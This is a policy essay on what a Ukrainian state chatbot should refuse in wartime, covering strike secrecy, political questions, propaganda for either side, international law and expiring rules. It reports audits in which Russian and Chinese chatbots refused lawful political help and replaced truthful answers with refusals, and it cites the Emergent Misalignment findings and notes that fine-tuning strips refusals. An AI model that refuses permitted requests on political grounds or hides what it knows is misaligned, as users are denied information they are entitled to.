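For each disputed question, the panel could publish the reference answer, the kind of claim it involves, the main sources and the date of the next review. The testers could publish any secret questions after each release. Panel members who disagreed with an answer could add a signed dissent, as judges do at the European Court of Human Rights. For example, a Polish member could object that the answer on Volhynia should use the word "genocide", and a Ukrainian member could object that it should say more about Polish reprisals. A history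 teacher could then show both objections to the class.

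## What a wartime state's model should refuse to say or write

Four kinds of request need separate rules: requests for facts that endanger soldiers or civilians, political questions about the war, requests for enemy propaganda, and requests for propaganda for the home side. A ministry that treats them all as "sensitive topics" will probably refuse too many political questions. For example, a school app might give the same refusal to a pupil asking about Volhynia and to a stranger asking which power station burned last night, although only answering the stranger could get people killed.

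### Facts that could get people killed

In March 2022 Ukraine's parliament added Article 114-2 to the criminal code. People who reveal the movement of weapons into or across Ukraine face three to five years in prison, and people who reveal an identifiable location of Ukrainian forces face five to eight. Anyone who does either in order to inform Russia faces up to twelve. People may repeat what the General Staff and certain other official bodies have already published.

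Courts apply the article to private messages as well as public posts. One woman told a relative in Russia where border guards were stationed (Ukrainian Judiciary, *State Border Guard Units of Ukraine classified as military formations*, 2025). Another filmed a military police site for her YouTube channel, which had 12,700 subscribers (Ukrainian Judiciary, *The Military Law Enforcement Service is a special law enforcement formation*, 2025). The Supreme Court held that the article applied in both cases. Пономаренко (2022) counts the article among the wartime provisions courts use most and notes that scholars dispute it.

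Secrecy about strike sites matters because a photograph or an address can help a missile crew decide whether to fire again, perhaps while rescuers are still digging. A chatbot adds another risk because it can infer a location from scattered posts about a closed road, a loud bang and a fire, even if none of them gives it.

In Ukrinform's *Real prison terms possible*, Andrii Kovalenko, who heads the state Center for Countering Disinformation, advises people not to film attack sites at all. An equally broad rule would be dangerous in a public assistant, because people living near a burning chemical warehouse need to know where it is. In 2022 the military made a narrower request, asking journalists to wait three hours before showing damage to civilian buildings and twelve hours for military sites.

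Imagine that a missile hits Kharkiv at two in the morning, and at eight a resident asks exactly what it struck. A model with a twelve-hour rule might answer:

> A missile hit the Kholodnohirskyi district at about 2 a.m., and rescuers report three people injured. This service is withholding the address and the extent of the damage until 2 p.m., because these details could help Russian forces aim another strike. It does this for every strike, whatever the target. If you are looking for a relative, the city's hotline can help.

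The resident learns what the answer leaves out, why, and when to ask again. The answer also omits a list of closed roads, which would help drivers but reveal the location. If the missile had released something poisonous, the model should name the place at once, because the danger to people downwind would outweigh the help to the missile crew.

The promise to treat every strike alike matters as much as the delay. If the model withheld details only when a missile had hit an army depot, Russian analysts could ask about every strike and learn from the refusals which ones had succeeded. For the same reason, the model could not use the shorter delay that applies to civilian buildings. The ministry should also keep secret locations out of the documents the assistant can search, since users can often persuade models to break their rules.

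Officials tend to apply this kind of secrecy too broadly. Ukraine's Prosecutor General's Office withholds even overall statistics on military offences, arguing that they could reveal the army's discipline and readiness and could also discredit it. The concern about readiness is fair, since Russian planners could infer from a sharp rise in desertion that Ukraine was short of soldiers. The concern about discrediting the army is about reputation, and a national total would not help Russia aim missiles. A truthful model should say that the office withholds the figures and why, and report any credible outside estimates.

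### Political questions about the war

Russian companies at first had their chatbots avoid questions about the war. In May 2024 Valery Fadeyev, head of the presidential Human Rights Council, complained that Yandex's and VKontakte's assistants would not discuss the status of Donetsk and Luhansk or the killings in Bucha, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024). Alexander Kraynov, Yandex's head of AI development, replied that avoiding the answer was "the best thing we can do for now", because a bad answer would probably have got the product banned. Igor Ashmanov, another council member, said that a child who asks about Bucha "should have one answer".

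By January 2026, Yandex's assistant, Alice, was mostly endorsing Kremlin claims when asked in Russian. *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026), which reports Policy Genome's comparison of chatbots across languages, says Alice did so in 86% of its Russian answers and refused none of the questions. In English, it refused 86% of the same questions. In Ukrainian, it mostly refused or repeated Kremlin claims, according to *Russia's war in Ukraine* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026).

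Six answers out of seven is 86%, so the exact rates matter less than the contrast between languages. The change since 2024 is consistent with Ashmanov's demand, but the audit cannot show that officials caused the change. Samokhodskyi says in *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda* that the project does not try to prove intent or cause.

Samokhodskyi also recorded Alice giving a correct English answer about Bucha and then replacing it with a refusal. His *I tested Russia's AI. It knows the truth* concludes that the system is programmed to hide what it knows. Alternatively, a separate filter may remove any answer on a forbidden subject, whether or not it is true. Such a filter would still hide the truth from users.

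Other tests also point to filters outside the models. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied et al., 2025) tested 14 models on 2,371 political figures in the six official UN languages. Sberbank's GigaChat and YandexGPT refused especially often in Russian, and both often gave identical, apparently pre-written replies. When Iva, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, ran a downloadable version of GigaChat directly, it refused only three of 21 politically sensitive questions in Russian and two in English. This was a quick, informal check of a newer model, so the comparison is only suggestive.

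Companies can also change such rules quickly. In August 2025 pro-war commentators noticed that GigaChat was recommending Meduza and other outlets that the Russian authorities had restricted or banned. Within about a day of press reports about this, it was recommending state agencies instead, according to Meduza's *Commitment to providing facts without bias* (2025).

A filter can even block the government's own account of the war. *Generic visuality of war* (2025) found that Kandinsky, a Russian image generator, blocked 49% of the study's prompts about the war, including some about Russia's "liberation" of Ukrainian cities.

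Refusals by Chinese models are more clearly political. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%, while GPT-4o never refused. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so general caution or weak technology is unlikely to explain it. One Chinese model did worse than refuse when it described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist.

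It is easier to test whether a refusal depends on politics by changing one detail of a request. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) compares requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity that differ only in the place names and the word for the government. Chinese models refused about 62 percentage points more often when the activity was in China than in a foreign country. Kimi, for instance, gave a plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city but sent the user to official channels when the city was Chinese.

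The same models refused to help people organise more often than they refused to help them complain. The table gives their refusal rates in all the settings.

| | Expressing an opinion | Organising other people |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Criticising the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

Liu and colleagues cannot say whether regulation caused this pattern, but it matches earlier research on Chinese censors, who often leave criticism up but remove posts that might lead to collective action.

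A democracy at war could end up doing something similar unintentionally. Martial law lets the Ukrainian authorities ban gatherings, so a cautious developer might have Siaivo decline to help with any protest. In July 2025 thousands of Ukrainians demonstrated against a law that weakened two anti-corruption agencies, and parliament reversed it within ten days. If a state chatbot had refused to help them write placards, the refusal would have favoured the government, even if it was worded neutrally.

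Kyivstar's lawyers could also reason as Kraynov did. Besides the law against justifying Russian aggression, the European Audiovisual Observatory describes a legal provision on insults and threats to soldiers and their families. A nervous developer might respond by making its model avoid every question about abuses in the army.

A ministry's chatbot should still decline to tell people whom to vote for, because a government that lets its model argue for a party would be campaigning with public money. But the model can describe what each party proposes. If it refuses to discuss the subject at all, people have to find the information elsewhere.

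Where they go next depends on which models are available. Samokhodskyi argues that when Western companies restrict access in places such as Belarus, they leave the market to Yandex and DeepSeek. He gives no figures on how many users switch, and Boris Rapoport estimates that more than half of Russian AI users rely on foreign models, which suggests that many people get round the restrictions. Doing so will be harder in Russian state offices. From March 2027 the government will be able to require them to use only approved "sovereign" or "national" models, though existing systems have until 2032, according to Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026).

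### Propaganda for the enemy

A Russian operative could ask Siaivo for fifty comments in natural Ukrainian, each in the voice of a different invented mother from Poltava, saying that the war is lost. Few people would object if Siaivo refused. Foreign propagandists often lack good Ukrainian, and a national model would give it to them for free.

OpenAI already bans accounts that use ChatGPT for covert influence operations, and Anthropic's usage policy forbids influence operations on behalf of states. In August 2026 OpenAI blocked a group of users in Russia and possibly Israel who had used ChatGPT to prepare social media posts for a hidden political campaign, according to The Moscow Times' *ChatGPT заблокировал аккаунты, связанные с российской операцией по дезинформации* (2026).

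OpenAI described two larger operations that October, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. Some of the operators' claims spread widely enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators placed or republished nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. Their AI-written comments on social media attracted little attention.

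The successful parts of both campaigns relied on invented people and a front organisation, which a language model can help create but cannot create alone. OpenAI could also see patterns across many conversations and close accounts. The ministry could do the same for Diia, but not for the version of Siaivo it plans to publish. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its refusals by fine-tuning it, so a refusal to write enemy propaganda would mainly stop amateurs and keep the ministry's own service out of such campaigns.

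Too broad a refusal would also hinder people fighting propaganda. A teacher may want an example of a Kremlin post for a lesson on manipulation, and a journalist may need the best version of Moscow's argument in order to answer it. Lapa's developers had language models write hundreds of propaganda claims to train their filter. A better rule would depend on what the user plans to do with the text. The model could write one labelled example with a rebuttal, but refuse to write fifty comments, each under a different false name.

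### Propaganda for the home side

A patriotic volunteer could also ask for fifty comments, in which invented Russian mothers say that the war is lost. A rule that banned only enemy propaganda would allow this. If GigaChat followed the same rule, it could write the reverse, so the rule fails the role-reversal test.

States under attack use such methods. In June 2024 The New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had paid about $2 million for a campaign in which fake accounts, posing as Americans, urged members of Congress to support the war in Gaza. The campaign used ChatGPT to write many of the posts. The ministry denied involvement. An Israeli who supported the war could still object to the campaign because it deceived citizens of the ally Israel most depended on.

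Ukraine has an alternative in "I Want to Live", a government project that openly tells Russian soldiers how to surrender safely. This is propaganda too, but a model should help write its messages if the promises are true and appear under the project's name. Ukraine could accept a similar project from Moscow, although a truthful Russian appeal would have to mention what UN monitors have reported about the torture of prisoners.

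A wartime state's model should refuse to invent citizens for open social networks, where Ukrainians, Poles and Americans will read the same posts as Russian officers. Some of the state's own officers would argue that a country fighting for survival should not bind itself to an American software company's usage rules. Armies may lawfully deceive enemy commanders, and a false radio message about the next offensive could save hundreds of lives. This justifies a looser rule for a military unit with a defined target, a commander who approves each operation and a lawyer who reviews it.

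### One system or two

Roman Kyslyi expects the military to use Siaivo, and sharing a model with civilians would save money. Soldiers need the same good Ukrainian as everyone else. A civilian assistant's rules would also allow much military communication, such as notices to families or briefings for foreign journalists.

An army tool may have to search unit positions, but the citizens' assistant should have no access to them. The two tools also need separate reputations. Britain kept its secret radio stations apart from the BBC so that listeners would go on trusting the BBC, and pupils using Mriia need to be able to trust it in the same way.

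There may also be a technical reason for separation. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. About a fifth of the model's answers to a set of unrelated questions were then harmful or deceptive. Training on fake social media posts might not have the same effect, but a ministry would be reckless to try it on the model that teaches schoolchildren.

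The two systems could start from the same published model and then have separate fine-tuning, documents, staff and names. Nothing the military team writes to deceive people should go into the civilian model's training text. Some would get there anyway through the open web, which is another reason to publish few deceptive posts.

### What the law allows

Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that binds both Ukraine and Russia, requires states to prohibit "any propaganda for war" and any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. In 1983 the UN Human Rights Committee explained that the ban on war propaganda covers propaganda for aggression but not advocacy of self-defence.

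On this reading, Siaivo may help write a recruitment poster for the Ukrainian army, but GigaChat should not help write one for the invasion. This difference has to rest on outside judgements, such as the General Assembly's vote of 141 to 5, rather than on each government's view of its own case, because Putin also called the invasion self-defence. The ban on incitement to hatred makes no exception for the country under attack, so neither model should write a call for violence against Russians as a people.

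A state does not need emergency powers to keep troop positions secret. Article 19 of the treaty protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information, but it allows restrictions set by law that are necessary for national security. Broader limits may require derogation, which means formally suspending part of a right during an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. In 2022, Ukraine notified the UN and the Council of Europe that it was derogating from rights including freedom of expression.

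A state may derogate only if it proclaims the emergency, goes no further than the situation strictly requires, and avoids discrimination. The Human Rights Committee adds that measures should be limited in duration, area and scope, and that no emergency excuses a state's own war propaganda or incitement to hatred. A twelve-hour delay on disclosing strike locations easily meets these conditions, but a ban on discussing the army's conduct anywhere in Ukraine until further notice would fail most of them.

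A refusal by Siaivo does little to restrict speech, since citizens remain free to talk and to ask someone else, and it is a much smaller matter than blocking a newspaper. But the Committee reads Article 19 as including a right of access to information that public bodies hold. If Diia becomes the usual way to reach the state, a refusal there will start to resemble officials not answering letters.

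The EU's ban on RT shows how far a court has let wartime limits on speech go. EU governments suspended RT's broadcasts in March 2022. RT France sued, and the EU's General Court upheld the ban that July. The judges accepted that the Russian state controlled the channel, that its output had continuously justified the aggression, and that the ban was meant to protect public order and security. They also gave weight to the fact that the ban was temporary and open to review, and that RT France could still do research and interviews.

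The judgment supports restrictions on an outlet that an aggressor controls. It gives little support for making a model refuse to explain RT's claims, since the court did not ban anyone from discussing the war or holding pro-Russian views. Critics object that government ministers imposed the ban, when an independent regulator could have examined individual programmes. The same objection applies to a ministry that writes its chatbot's list of forbidden subjects without outside review.

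Foreign chatbots have also weakened the ban. Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom organisation, found in 2026 that most of them still gave users material from sanctioned Russian outlets, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). A rule for chatbots should distinguish between quoting a line from RT to refute it and presenting the RT article as news.

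### Whether wartime refusals should expire

Strike locations lose most of their military value within hours, but officials have little reason to end a rule against revealing them if it spares them awkward questions. If the rule expired automatically, they would have to give a reason for keeping it. The US Congress set end dates for several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001. It renewed them repeatedly, but three lapsed in 2020 when it failed to agree.

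Ukraine's renewals of martial law are also evidence against relying on end dates to limit a model's refusals. Parliament has extended martial law more than a dozen times, usually for 90 days. Those extensions were justified while Russian troops were advancing, but they show that renewal can become routine, and a chatbot's refusals would get less scrutiny than martial law does.

A ceasefire would not make it safe to publish air-defence positions, the routes people used to escape occupied towns, or the names of those who helped them. If a rule against revealing these lapsed because an official missed a date, someone in Melitopol might be harmed. Rules against inventing citizens or inciting hatred should have no end date, because they are as useful in peace as in war.

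Given these objections, different rules should last for different periods. A delay on strike results can end after twelve hours, while a rule protecting informants can stay until a court or a security review lifts it. Refusals on political subjects should lapse with each 90-day period of martial law, unless the ministry publishes a reason for renewing them and an outside panel agrees. Ukraine could put these time limits into the AI law that, according to Glavcom, the ministry planned to have ready by the end of 2026.

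If engineers train a refusal into Siaivo, it will remain in every downloaded copy after the legal rule has ended, just as Tilde cannot easily put back the Russian articles on war and history that it left out. The engineers should therefore put temporary refusals in the run-time instructions or in a separate filter, where they can be set to expire.

The date matters most for elections. When martial law ends, Ukrainians will vote for a parliament and a president for the first time since 2019, and they will judge how the government fought the war. If Siaivo still refused to discuss the failed offensives, the draft offices or the dead, voters would get no answers from the state's assistant on the main subject of the campaign.
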